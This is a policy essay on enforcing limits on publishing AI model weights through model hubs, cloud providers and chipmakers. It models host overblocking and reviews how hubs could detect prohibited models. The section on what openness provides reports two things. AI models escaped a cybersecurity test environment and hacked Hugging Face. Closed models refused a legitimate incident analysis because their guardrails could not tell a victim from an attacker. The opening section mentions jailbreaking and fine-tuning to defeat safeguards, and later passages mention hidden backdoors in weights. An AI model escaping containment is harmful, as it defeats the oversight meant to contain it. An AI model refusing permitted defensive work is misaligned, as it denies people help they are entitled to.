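# What It Costs Openness to Enforce AI Release Limits Through Model Hubs, Clouds and Chipmakers

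## Who could enforce a release limit, and what openness provides

A trained AI model is a file of numbers, often billions of them, called parameters or weights. Training sets their values, which determine what the model produces from a given input. A developer can keep the file on its own servers and sell access to the model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude, or it can publish the file. Open weights are weights that a developer has published so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. Fierce Network's *Open-weight AI vs. open-source AI* explains that an open-source model exposes more of what went into it, such as code, architecture and documentation. News reports often use "open weights" and "open source" interchangeably.

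A release limit is a rule or norm against publishing the weights of certain models, usually the most capable. The case for one starts with the fact that nobody can recall the weights once they are published (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025, *Beyond the Binary*). Users can also get past the built-in safeguards by fine-tuning (training the model further on their own data) or by jailbreaking (writing prompts that evade the safeguards).

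This argument is several years old. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, collected some of the early positions. The Centre for the Governance of AI thought publishing some highly capable models of the near future might carry risks extreme enough to outweigh the benefits. David Evan Harris didn't want any single entity to act as gatekeeper to the technology, but he also thought unsecured AI posed an enormous risk. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) studied whether model weights should be freely downloadable and, as Farahany recounts, set out three options. It favoured gathering evidence over restricting publication at that point. Much of that debate concerned models that did not yet exist. By 2026 developers were publishing models only months behind the best closed ones.

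### Why one release is enough

How well a release limit works depends on the least willing developer anywhere in the world, because a person who wants a dangerous capability needs only one model that has it. Most rules do some good even when compliance is patchy. If nine factories in ten cut their emissions, for example, the air gets cleaner. But suppose ten developers can each train a model with a dangerous capability, and nine keep the weights private while the tenth publishes. Anyone can then copy the file, and every copy is as good as the original, so the public is nearly as exposed as if all ten had published. The nine have given up the benefits of publication for little gain in safety.

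Several such developers exist. Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, including GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8, according to Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. An American norm does not bind the companies that make them. Hedlin cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK government's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models trail the best closed models by four to seven months in cyber capabilities. For the one-defector problem, this suggests that restraint by the leading closed developers delays the open release of comparable cyber capabilities by roughly that long while others keep publishing.

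The figure is rough, and the gap depends on what one measures. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) notes that the institute compared Chinese models from mid-April with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched in July, looked to Uren like a significant advance on the April models. One general index ranked it third among all models, but Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* reported that a joint British and American evaluation found its cyber capabilities significantly below those of other frontier models.

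A limit that bound only American developers could also lead people to use other countries' models. Just Security argued in August 2026 that shutting down American open-weight development likely would not slow Chinese progress and would shift global adoption of open AI toward Chinese models.

The defecting developer's own government could solve much of this problem. Uren cites emerging reports that Beijing is considering export controls on new open-weight models. If Beijing adopted them, the supply of capable open weights would shrink without any American rule. Otherwise, a government that cannot command the developer has to act somewhere between the developer and the user.

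### What hubs, clouds and chipmakers control

The intermediaries here are model hubs, cloud providers and chipmakers. Some are also chokepoints, which handle so much activity that a rule applied to them reaches most users. Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, so export controls can work only at the right chokepoints. Critics of export controls also point to intermediaries. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) urges policymakers to abandon controls that fail to achieve their aims, and describes the firms that provide access to models as often the best positioned.

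A company that runs a model for others can cut off every user. According to Khawam, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic on 12 June 2026 that it needed a licence to export its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer worldwide, including Americans, whom the order did not cover. Access returned on 1 July. Anthropic could do this because the models were closed and ran on servers it could switch off. Nobody could have done the same to published weights.

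A model hub, a site where people upload and download models, controls distribution. The main one is Hugging Face, which the chipmaker Nvidia has agreed to buy. Announcing the deal in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) wrote that the hub has more than 3 million models and 18 million users, and that more than 200,000 companies use it. A hub can refuse an upload, delete a model's page or make users apply before they download, but it cannot stop a developer from posting the same file on another site.

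Cloud providers have two relevant businesses, hosted running and rented computing. In hosted running, customers use models from the provider's catalogue on the provider's machines. Amazon's SageMaker service lists 436 open-weight models, according to the newsletter Invenew, and Amazon could drop any of them. In rented computing, customers hire machines and load whatever software and weights they like. The provider knows who is paying and how much capacity they use, but it would have to inspect their work to learn which model is running. A rule for rented computing therefore tends to restrict who can rent machines or how much they can use, rather than which models they run.

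Chipmakers decide whom they sell to and what functions they build into a chip. Once a chip has left the factory, the maker has little influence over its use unless it built in some means of remote control. Some open-weight models need specialised hardware, as Hedlin notes, but others are small enough to run on a personal device, and restrictions on data-centre chips would not affect those. Hardware restrictions are also imprecise, because a chip that can run a prohibited model can also run permitted ones.

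If hubs, clouds and chipmakers all cooperated, a prohibited model would disappear from the main hub and from cloud catalogues. Anyone who still wanted it would have to find a copy elsewhere and, for a large model, a machine able to run it. This would probably deter most casual users, but it would not remove the copies people already had. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the industry's defence of openness, concedes that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. A hub therefore prevents much more by refusing the first upload than by deleting the page after a week of downloads.

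### What openness provides

Open weights let an organisation use a model privately, so nobody else sees the data or decides whether the task is acceptable. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Uren reports that Hugging Face first tried to analyse the intrusion with leading closed models. This meant sending them real attack commands, and the models refused the task because their safety guardrails could not distinguish a victim from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own hardware. The model worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that would usually take days, and no sensitive data left the company. Hugging Face has an interest in telling this story, and few organisations could have set up the model so quickly. Still, a closed service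 could not have given the same assurance about the data.

According to Just Security, most governments, universities, startups and public-interest institutions will never have the resources to build a frontier model from scratch, and many cannot afford to depend entirely on proprietary systems. They instead adapt open models to local languages and legal frameworks. The result is a derivative model, which is a model made from another by further training, merging or compression. If a release limit removes the parent model, these institutions lose the starting point for this work.

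Independent research also depends on access to model weights. With them, outsiders can examine a model's internal workings and retrain it to see what changes, which a developer's paid interface rarely allows. When the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in 2025, safety researchers outside the large laboratories could study a system close to the frontier.

Industry stresses competition most among the benefits of openness. Microsoft published the industry letter on 24 July 2026, and more than 230 companies and organisations signed it, according to dri.es' *Responsibility follows control*. The letter argues that open weights lower costs by increasing competition among model developers and across clouds, chips and applications. It gives no figures, and many signatories sell the computing that open models run on. The signatories include Hugging Face, Amazon, Google,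 Nvidia, AMD and Intel, so a government that enforced a release limit through model hubs, clouds and chipmakers would be relying on companies that had publicly opposed premature restrictions on open models.

Few participants in the 2026 debate defend a general ban on open-weight models. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that both companies oppose one. According to dri.es, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and asked for mandatory safety testing of sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Tech Policy Press called a ban a terrible idea but said that this does not exempt open models from the duty to reduce risk. The remaining dispute is over which models are dangerous enough to withhold, and someone must decide that before an intermediary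 can enforce a limit.

### The legal position in December 2026

No US rule in force in early December 2026 bars a hub or cloud provider from hosting model weights just because they are open. Lawyers still discuss a ban as a hypothetical. In November, Meyers asked in *Where the Weight Lies* (2026) what a ban would look like and whether anyone could implement it. An export rule that the Biden administration issued in January 2025, and the Trump administration later dropped, covered the weights of certain closed models but exempted published weights.

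The closest thing to a federal review of new models is a voluntary White House framework that grew out of an executive order of 2 June 2026. Developers submit advanced models to the government for testing before release. Three people familiar with the policy told POLITICO that it would not apply to open-weight models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, the text explicitly says that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their release. Open-weight models that achieve a breakthrough in capability could still face review later, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026).

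All of this rests on reporting, because the White House has not published the framework. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the administration finalised it in August and had not released it by 10 September. In mid-October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) still listed which models it covers as an open question. The administration had previewed the text to industry but largely left out open-source developers, according to Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026), so many of the people whom the framework reportedly exempts have been unable to confirm the exemption.

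Developments since August have mostly concerned developers. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the White House issued an executive order on "super intelligence" and an industry accord on 29 September, and that the vice president presented both as a choice to work with AI companies instead of regulating them. Six frontier developers are partners in the accord. According to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, a new body called the Super Intelligence Force is to put the accord into practice, and its head may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Daws also reported that Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, an outside expert, recommended open-weight security to the Force as a priority.

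Congress has three substantial bills before it, none of which has become law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Main mechanism |
|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies; the Commerce Secretary could block a release |
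| MONITOR Act | A licence before any advanced model's release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification, with no binding federal safety standards |

Hashim and colleagues describe the duties as falling on developers. A licensing rule like the one in the MONITOR Act would be a release limit if it covered the publication of weights, but it would not specify what a hub must do when a foreign developer uploads a model without a licence. It might also face a constitutional challenge. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) argues that it is unclear whether weights count as speech, and recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing regime either way.

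The measures considered against Chinese models would affect intermediaries more directly. In 2025 the administration considered an order that would have made US companies liable for security breaches caused by Chinese models they hosted. It has also weighed putting Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, a Commerce Department register of foreign organisations subject to special licence requirements. Axios says listing would effectively cut off US access without a licence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that such designations were "on the table". He cited distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, which US officials accuse Moonshot of doing covertly and on an industrial scale. On that ground, a laboratory would be listed for how it made its model, regardless of how dangerous the published weights were. The Entity List mainly restricts what others may supply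 to a listed organisation, so its effect on a file already hosted on an American hub is uncertain.

A rule that did bind intermediaries could harm openness in four ways: hosts would block harmless models, research and other legitimate work would become harder, power would concentrate in a few companies, and some open-source developers would stop publishing.

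## Why a liable host removes more than the rule requires

Suppose a law makes a model hub liable whenever it hosts a prohibited model, but the hub cannot be sure which models are prohibited. Keeping a model earns the hub a small benefit, b, through traffic, subscriptions and goodwill. If a court later finds that the model was prohibited, which happens with probability p, the hub loses L in penalties, damages and legal fees. Keeping the model is worth b − pL on average and removing it is worth zero, so a hub that cares only about money removes the model once p exceeds b/L.

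Suppose, for illustration, that b is $5 and L is $100,000. The hub then removes any model with more than a 1 in 20,000 chance of being prohibited. If the model is also worth $500 to the public, and a prohibited model does $100,000 of harm, the same as L, then society gains $505 from keeping the model. It should accept a risk of up to 505/100,000, or about 1 in 200, which is about 100 times the risk the hub will accept.

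The result is overblocking, which means removing or refusing material that the rule does not prohibit. Suppose a hub hosts 10,000 models, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being prohibited. Keeping them all would bring $5.05 million in benefits and, on average, $1 million in harm from ten prohibited models. But the hub weighs the $1 million only against its own $50,000 benefit, so it removes all 10,000, including about 9,990 that the rule allows.

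More careful checking would save few of these models. The hub loses at most $5 by removing a model, so even a perfect answer about that model is worth no more than $5 to it, and a few minutes of a lawyer's time cost more. Kreimer (2006), in *Censorship by Proxy*, likewise observed that dropping a marginal website is almost always cheaper than hiring a lawyer.

### Who receives the benefit

Charging a company for the full harm it causes usually gives it good incentives. It fails here because the hub receives only $5 of the $505 in benefit. The rest goes to the model's users and the people they serve, few of whom pay the hub anything. A liability of about $990 would bring the hub's threshold to the right level, but a legislator would have to know what each model was worth to the public to set that figure.

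In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) coined the term "gatekeeper liability" for the liability of private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation from wrongdoers. He grouped it with other rules that apply to people other than the main culprit, such as accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. These rules mostly supplement direct action against the wrongdoer. A release limit aimed at a foreign developer would have no direct action to supplement, so enforcement would depend entirely on the hub's decision.

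Kreimer applied the idea to the internet, where governments were pressing service providers and search engines to block material that the governments could not reach themselves. He noted that this approach attracts regulators because the intermediary bears most of the cost of monitoring. But a threatened penalty can easily exceed the little that an intermediary earns from any one customer. If the risk is unclear, a cautious company may drop the customer even when the expected loss is no greater than the expected gain, much as people buy insurance. In the terms used above, its threshold is then lower than b/L.

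Kreimer also found that intermediaries block more than the offending material, because cutting off a whole domain is easier than finding one page. A hub could likewise close a developer's account or delete every derivative of a suspect model.

The missing $500 does not fully explain why a host is a worse judge than the developer, because developers don't collect all of it either. Collateral censorship occurs when a private intermediary suppresses other people's speech to avoid liability for it. In *Collateral Censorship and the Limits of Intermediary Immunity*, Wu (2011) argued that its distinctive harm is the suppression beyond what speakers would impose on themselves under the same law. An intermediary suppresses more because it gets none of the reputation, sense of having helped or satisfaction of self-expression that speakers gain. If publishing a model is worth $200 to its developer,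 the developer will accept a risk of 1 in 500, forty times what the hub will accept.

The developer also knows more about the model, because it chose the training data and can run tests for months, while a hub with millions of models has little time for each. In principle the developer could pay the hub to take the risk, or promise to cover its losses. Wu doubted that such bargains would solve the problem, since negotiating over each item costs too much and a promise to pay is worth little if the money is unlikely to be collected. A student who uploads an experiment, for example, could not credibly promise to cover a $100,000 loss.

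The pressure to remove a model is uneven because b varies from model to model. A hub would lose many visitors by dropping a famous model and almost none by dropping an obscure adaptation for a minority language. Unless the famous model also carries a much larger L, the hub will drop the obscure one first.

### When the liability applies

Under strict liability, the host pays for a prohibited model even if it did not know the model was there. The b/L threshold then applies to every file on the site, including files nobody at the company has looked at. Wu expected a message board under this rule to end open posting and approve each message before it appeared, so that much lawful speech would go unpublished because the staff could not get to it. On a hub, uploads would wait in a queue for approval.

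The US Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *Smith v. California* (1959). A bookseller had been convicted under a city ordinance for stocking an obscene book, and prosecutors did not have to prove that he knew its contents. The court struck the ordinance down, reasoning that booksellers would stock only what they had inspected. Keller, who has studied laws that push platforms to silence legal speech, treats such bookstore cases as important guidance for the internet. American courts have said little on the question since, because statutes protecting intermediaries mean they have rarely needed to decide it. The bookstore cases would help a model hub only if courts treated weights as speech, which is unsettled.

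Under a knowledge standard, the host is liable only for prohibited models it knew about. L is effectively zero for a file that nobody has examined, so the host keeps it. This prevents mass removal, but it also gives the host a reason not to inspect files, since finding something doubtful creates liability. Lawmakers can weaken that incentive by holding the host responsible for what it should have known, but this brings back some of the pressure to remove.

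Under notice and takedown, a host removes material after a complaint to keep its safe harbour, a legal protection from liability for those who meet stated conditions. The host can ignore files that nobody has complained about, but once a complaint arrives, it risks liability only if it refuses to remove the material. Wu warned that hosts might then remove whatever anyone complained about, without much thought for the merits. The people who complain would then decide what is removed.

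### The draft order on Chinese models

The order the White House considered in 2025 would have made American companies that host Chinese models directly liable for breaches. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*, these companies would also have had to guarantee security to host the models. Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation killed the order, along with three other measures against Chinese models. Some of those officials have since left, and Axios reported in July 2026 that the launch of Kimi K3 had revived the effort.

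The order has not taken effect. Sharma wrote in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (September 2026) that the administration was reportedly weighing such an order, and that every restriction Congress has enacted works through the government's own purchasing. Zhou found in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026) that by mid-October the government had not put Chinese open-weight developers on the Entity List over distillation either.

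Under such an order, p would be the probability of a security breach for which the host was liable, and L would be the resulting loss. The host could be liable even if the model was neither prohibited nor especially capable. A cloud provider's b would be its income from the model minus what the same customers would spend on a replacement from its catalogue. This difference could be small or even negative, because Chinese models are cheap. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* put the price of DeepSeek-V4-Pro at $0.87 per million output tokens (the word fragments a model produces), against $50 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. If a provider stood to lose $10,000 a year by dropping a Chinese model and $20 million from a breach, it would drop the model once the annual risk of a breach reached 1 in 2,000.

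The guarantee might matter more than the liability. A provider can secure its own servers, but no available test can prove that a model's weights contain no hidden backdoor. A careful legal department might therefore refuse to sign the guarantee at any realistic level of risk.

Some of this liability would fall outside Wu's definition of collateral censorship. He excluded liability aimed at the intermediary itself, such as a suit against an internet provider that failed to scan a customer's email for viruses as promised. That exception also covers a cloud provider that leaves its own servers open to attack, but not a flaw that the developer built into the weights, because the developer could sensibly answer for that flaw and the host would be liable in its place. An order limited to the host's own security failures would therefore give providers much less reason to drop Chinese models. Axios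 does not specify which failures the draft covered. One of its sources, a person close to the administration, expected the measures under consideration to chill both Chinese open models and the American companies that rely on them.

### What hosts do with copyright complaints

The United States has used notice and takedown for copyright on a large scale since 1998, when Congress passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. A host that removes material promptly after a valid complaint keeps its safe harbour. If it refuses and turns out to be wrong, it may owe up to $150,000 for each infringed work. With b at $5, a host facing that maximum would keep a file only if it was more than 99.99% sure that the complaint was mistaken.

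For *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016) confidentially surveyed and interviewed nearly three dozen online services and senders of notices. Most of the services reported removing material even when unsure that the complaint was sound, and four reported removing everything that complainants asked them to. One, which had a review board for difficult cases, described each refusal as betting the company. The threshold model predicts this behaviour. The interviews do not measure how much lawful material was removed, and companies may exaggerate a burden they would like Congress to lighten.

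The researchers and a team of law students also checked by hand a random sample of 1,826 removal requests, drawn from more than 108 million filed in an archive between May and October 2013. In 4.2% of cases, the targeted material clearly did not match the work that the sender claimed to own. One music-industry notice about a song by the singer Usher, for instance, targeted a film called *House of Usher*. In 28.4% of cases, including many of these mismatches, the request's validity was clearly in question, for reasons such as a vague description of the work or a possible fair-use defence. When material had disappeared before the team could check it, they assumed the request was valid, so the true rates may be higher.

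A separate sample of 1,732 requests to Google Image Search looked worse, with 70.2% raising serious questions. One person had sent more than half of the requests in the sample, and without hers the share was 36.8%.

These error rates are for removal requests, and a questionable request isn't necessarily wrong. Google had reported granting 97.5% of requests overall. If that rate held for the main sample, Google would have granted at least four in ten of the clearly mismatched requests, even if it had refused only mismatched ones. Almost all the requests in the sample concerned Google Web Search, where a removal hides a link but leaves the file in place.

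Some services behaved better than the model predicts. Most respondents still received few enough complaints for staff to read them, and one large company might have as many as fifteen people examine a hard case. Sites with loyal communities were the most willing to push back. One sometimes asked senders to withdraw complaints against material that looked like fair use, but removed the material if the sender insisted. The reasons are partly commercial. Users who feel badly treated can leave, so b is larger than the income from a single file. But staff also described a commitment to their users' freedom of expression. Hugging Face depends on a community of developers, so it might show similar restraint.

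### A program and a personals page

GitHub, the largest site for sharing software code, also acted cautiously and then reconsidered. In October 2020 the Recording Industry Association of America demanded that GitHub remove youtube-dl, a free program for downloading videos from YouTube and other sites. The program has many lawful uses, such as saving footage for journalism. The association argued that it circumvented YouTube's copy protection, and pointed to music videos named in the program's test code. GitHub took the program down, although the law sets out a notice-and-takedown procedure only for claims of infringement, not for claims of circumvention.

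Developers protested loudly. Lawyers at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, wrote to GitHub on behalf of the program's maintainers, who removed the references to the music videos. GitHub restored the program about three and a half weeks after the demand. It also promised to have experts review future circumvention claims and to resolve doubtful cases in the developer's favour, and it set up a $1 million legal defence fund. The protest had given GitHub a reason to reverse the removal. An obscure program in the same legal position would have drawn no such protest and might well have stayed down.

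In 2018 the US Congress passed the Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act (FOSTA), which weakened a federal statute that had protected websites from most liability for what their users posted. Reason, a libertarian magazine, discussed FOSTA as a case of censorship by proxy. Within days of the Senate's vote, before the president had signed the bill, the classified advertising site Craigslist closed its entire American personals section, which had carried many ordinary advertisements from people looking for a date. Craigslist said it could not take the risk without jeopardising its other services, and it never reopened the section.

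The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that prosecutors had used the new offence only once by early 2021. Hosts respond to the legal risk they think a law creates, so a release limit could lead a hub to remove whole sections even if the government never brought a case. Craigslist is only one company, though, and nobody has measured what share of the advertisements it dropped would have been lawful under the new rules.

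### Ways to correct the incentive

Uploaders rarely file counter-notices, which defenders of notice and takedown point to as a way to contest a removal. If the complainant does not sue within a set period after a counter-notice, the host may restore the material without losing its safe harbour. Only one of the services and copyright owners that Urban and colleagues asked received more than a handful of counter-notices a year. Uploaders have to give the complainant their name and address, and then wait at least ten days. Services also said that most users know little copyright law and find takedown notices frightening.

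Some of the people who do use the counter-notice procedure are not the ones it was meant to protect. One copyright owner had sent Google almost 9,000 notices in two years and received seven counter-notices. Two followed the owner's own administrative errors, and the other five came from Russian or Ukrainian file-sharing sites that knew the owner would not sue them in those countries. A counter-notice system for models might similarly favour a reckless foreign uploader over a cautious student.

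Penalties for false complaints target the senders. Copyright law already has them, but victims must prove that the sender knowingly misrepresented the facts, and can recover only proven losses. Urban and colleagues recommended making senders swear to the substance of their claims, lowering the standard of proof and raising the penalty. These changes would improve the average complaint, but hosts would still have little to gain from defending a file. Urban and colleagues therefore also proposed reforming the statutory damages that make hosts afraid to refuse complaints.

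Tushnet (2012) made the more direct suggestion that lawmakers should at least consider deterring intermediaries from interfering with lawful speech, since American immunity rules favour companies that provide access over both speakers and the people their speech harms. In the threshold model, a host that owes W for each permitted model it removes will remove a model only when p exceeds (b + W)/(L + W). With W at $500, the threshold rises from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 199, almost exactly where it should be. The practical obstacles are that somebody has to prove the model was permitted and that hosts usually reserve the right to remove whatever they like.

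Immunity, which sets L to zero, ends the pressure to remove too much, but it also leaves a host with no legal reason to remove anything, including a model it knows is prohibited. Wu described how American courts have read the main immunity statute this way, so a message board need not delete a defamatory post even when the victim asks. Critics of the statute think protecting victims justifies losing some lawful speech. Bad publicity gives an immune host some reason to act, and hubs do remove some models under their own policies, but this depends on someone noticing.

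The strongest reason to accept overblocking is that a prohibited model might do far more harm than its host would pay for. Suppose the harm is $10.1 million and L stays at $100,000. The right threshold is 505/10,100,000, or 1 in 20,000, which the liable hub already uses. For a model that could help someone cause a disaster, even this hub would be too lenient, and fear of bankruptcy would not correct it, because no company can lose more than it owns. Whether such a hub removes too much therefore depends on how dangerous the prohibited models are and how much deleting one hub's copy reduces the danger.

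### From copyrighted files to model weights

Of the copyright evidence, the interviews with hosts apply best to model hubs. Much like the services that Urban and colleagues studied, a hub handles huge numbers of files from strangers, earns little from most of them and cannot easily tell whether they are legal. If refusing a complaint could bring a large penalty and removing a model costs the hub almost nothing, hubs would probably also remove models when in doubt.

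The copyright error rates apply much less well to release limits. Most of the questionable requests came from automated systems working for companies that wanted as many infringing links removed as possible, and release limits have no obvious equivalent of these companies. Mistakes might be very rare if only a regulator could send notices and each notice identified an exact file. But if anyone could complain, developers could use the system against their competitors, as some copyright complainants already do.

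Judging a complaint would also be harder. A reviewer can often play a song and compare it with the original, but nobody can tell from a file of weights whether the model gives useful help with a cyberattack, and the answer may change after a user trains it further. Tom's Hardware notes that companies routinely fine-tune, compress and distil Chinese models until it is hard to tell where the foreign model ends and a domestic one begins. A hub told to remove one model and its derivatives would have to decide how much of the original a derivative must contain before the rule covers it. With $5 at stake, the hub would have little reason to decide in the uploader's favour.

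## How a hub would identify prohibited models, and how often it would be wrong

A hub that wanted to remove only prohibited models would first have to find them. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Hugging Face had 3,273,389 public models on 26 November 2026. It had about 2.9 million in July, so it was gaining nearly 3,000 a day. To find prohibited models, the hub could compare files with a list of banned ones, read uploaders' descriptions, trace which earlier models each model was built from, estimate its size or training compute, or run it and see what it does.

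### Fingerprints, names and tags

A file fingerprint, or hash, is a short string of characters computed from a file. Identical files have the same fingerprint, but changing a single weight produces a completely different one. A hub would need a list of the prohibited files' fingerprints, perhaps from a regulator or another hub. Hubs already compute fingerprints to check that files arrive intact, so comparing them with the list would cost well under a cent per model. The comparison would almost never flag a harmless model unless the list was compiled carelessly. For example, a model's page also holds auxiliary files, such as its vocabulary, and a list that included those would match every unrelated model that shares them.

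Fingerprints catch only exact copies. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped the family relationships among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One of their examples, a language model from IBM's Granite series, had 18 direct descendants. Thirteen of these were quantised versions, which store the same weights less precisely to save space. Their makers weren't trying to evade anything, but a list of only IBM's own files would miss all 13.

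Searching names, tags and descriptions costs almost nothing either, but it catches only models whose uploaders are open about a prohibited purpose. In 2023 Civitai, a site for sharing image-generation models, had a rule that staff would review new images from any model marked as representing a real person or a minor. Gorwa and Veale (2024), in *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, doubted that anyone who intended to make abusive images would volunteer for review. They also described uploaders who hid a model's purpose behind coded terms. If a hub started removing models because of their tags, more uploaders would presumably leave the tags off.

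Word searches also flag harmless models. The most downloaded model in Laufer and colleagues' data has "nsfw", the usual abbreviation for explicit material, in its name. It detects explicit images, probably for content moderation, so a filter that blocked the abbreviation would have removed a tool for enforcing the same policy. A search of description pages would also miss about a third of the models because they had no such page.

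### Ancestry, and how a block spreads

Hugging Face lets uploaders say which model they started from, and a program can read this field at almost no cost. But the field is optional and nobody verifies it. *modelDNA* (2026), which presents a tool for tracing ancestry, cites a finding that more than 60% of the hub's models have no documented parent. Some of these were trained from scratch and have no parent to document. Still, anyone uploading a version of a prohibited model can leave the field blank, so checking it would mostly catch people who filled it in honestly.

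The effect on those people could be large. The Granite family contained 147 models over five generations when Laufer and colleagues collected their data. If a hub mistakenly flagged IBM's original model and blocked it along with every declared descendant, it would wrongly remove all 147. Two other families they diagrammed were considerably bigger, and some lines of descent ran to nearly 40 generations. These figures count only documented links, so the real families are larger, though a hub that relied on declarations would miss the undocumented members.

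There is a reason to block descendants: a compressed copy of a dangerous model can do nearly everything the original can, so a rule that exempted derivatives would be easy to evade. But other descendants have little in common with the original. Laufer and colleagues found that the child's listed task differed from the parent's in 23% of parent-and-child pairs. For example, a developer might retrain a text generator to sort customer complaints, and the result might be useless to an attacker. The hub would have to examine each descendant to separate such models from the dangerous ones. Documentation helps less with each generation, because a child's description is on average about half as long as its parent's.

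Merging, which combines the weights of several models into one, makes descent harder to define and to trace. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) points out that methods for reconstructing ancestry become unreliable when developers merge models. If someone blends a prohibited model equally with a harmless one, then blends the result equally with another harmless one, and so on for five rounds in total, the prohibited model contributes about 3% of the final weights but is still an ancestor. Laufer and colleagues expect that nearly all models may become connected in one network if merging grows more popular. A ban on all descendants would then cover far more models than it would now.

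Two techniques can detect undeclared ancestry. The tool in *modelDNA* samples weights from fixed positions in a model's file and compares them with samples from possible parents. For a model with 7 billion parameters, it reads 100 to 300 megabytes, or roughly 1 to 2% of a typical file, so checking each model takes few resources. *modelDNA* treats a false match as a worse error than a missed one, whereas a liable hub would have the opposite priority.

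The other technique compares answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) gives the same prompts to the suspect model, a possible parent and a set of unrelated models. The test reports a family link if the suspect agrees with the possible parent significantly more often than with any of the others. The hub has to run the models, but it needs no access to their weights. The test allows up to a 5% risk of a false link by chance. If it reached that limit across 3 million models, it would wrongly link 150,000 of them to a prohibited parent. Further false links could arise because two medical models built independently may give similar answers. According to the paper, the method is sound only when nobody is deliberately trying to defeat it.

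Both techniques identify a relative, which leaves open whether the relative is dangerous.

### Size and training compute

A release limit might instead cover every model above a certain number of parameters. A hub could usually check this at negligible cost, because a program can read the number from the start of the file. But size is a poor guide to danger. The limit would cover a large translation model, and a large general model whose developer had removed hazardous material from the training data. It would miss a small model that had learned a dangerous skill by imitating a large one.

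Training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, is a better guide to capability, but the weights don't record it. A common estimate is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens in the training data. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ calculations. With 30 trillion tokens it gives 1.26 × 10²⁵, which is above the 10²⁵ at which European Union law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Both models would take up 140 gigabytes. The hub would have to ask the developer for the number of tokens, and a developer who wanted to avoid the limit could lie.

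A compute limit would also extend to derivatives if it counted the parent model's training. A student who retrains the larger of these models for an hour produces a model with almost the same total compute, so the limit would cover the student's version whatever that version does. If the limit didn't count the parent's training, anyone could escape it by retraining a prohibited model for an hour.

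### Testing what a model does

A hub can observe the capability that a release limit targets only by running the model, which requires suitable tasks, hardware and a way to score the answers. Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026), in *Unmoderated by Design*, carried out a very simple test of this kind for AI Forensics, a European non-profit. They identified the models behind the highest-ranked image-editing apps on Hugging Face, gave each one an AI-generated picture of a person, and used a one-line prompt to make the person topless. Seven of the top nine did so.

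An update of 5 August to AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) describes a prototype that automatically tests whether an app can produce such images. The organisation ran it on Hugging Face's apps, found some that could, and concluded that automatic detection was technically feasible. Testing for this capability probably takes little work, because the apps are already running and a few pictures may be enough to show whether an app has it.

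A capability test can also catch many legitimate tools. All nine models powered general image-editing apps, which people use to remove backgrounds and repair old photographs. A ban on any model that can undress a person would have blocked most of the leading image editors. Banning only models designed for that purpose would spare them, but the hub would then need evidence of the designer's intentions, which testing the model cannot provide.

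Cyber capabilities take longer to test. Anthropic found that one leading Chinese open-weight model produced working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts (reported in 何, 2026, *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*). If the attempts are independent, a hub that made ten would see all of them fail 28% of the time and might pass the model as safe. It would need 24 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

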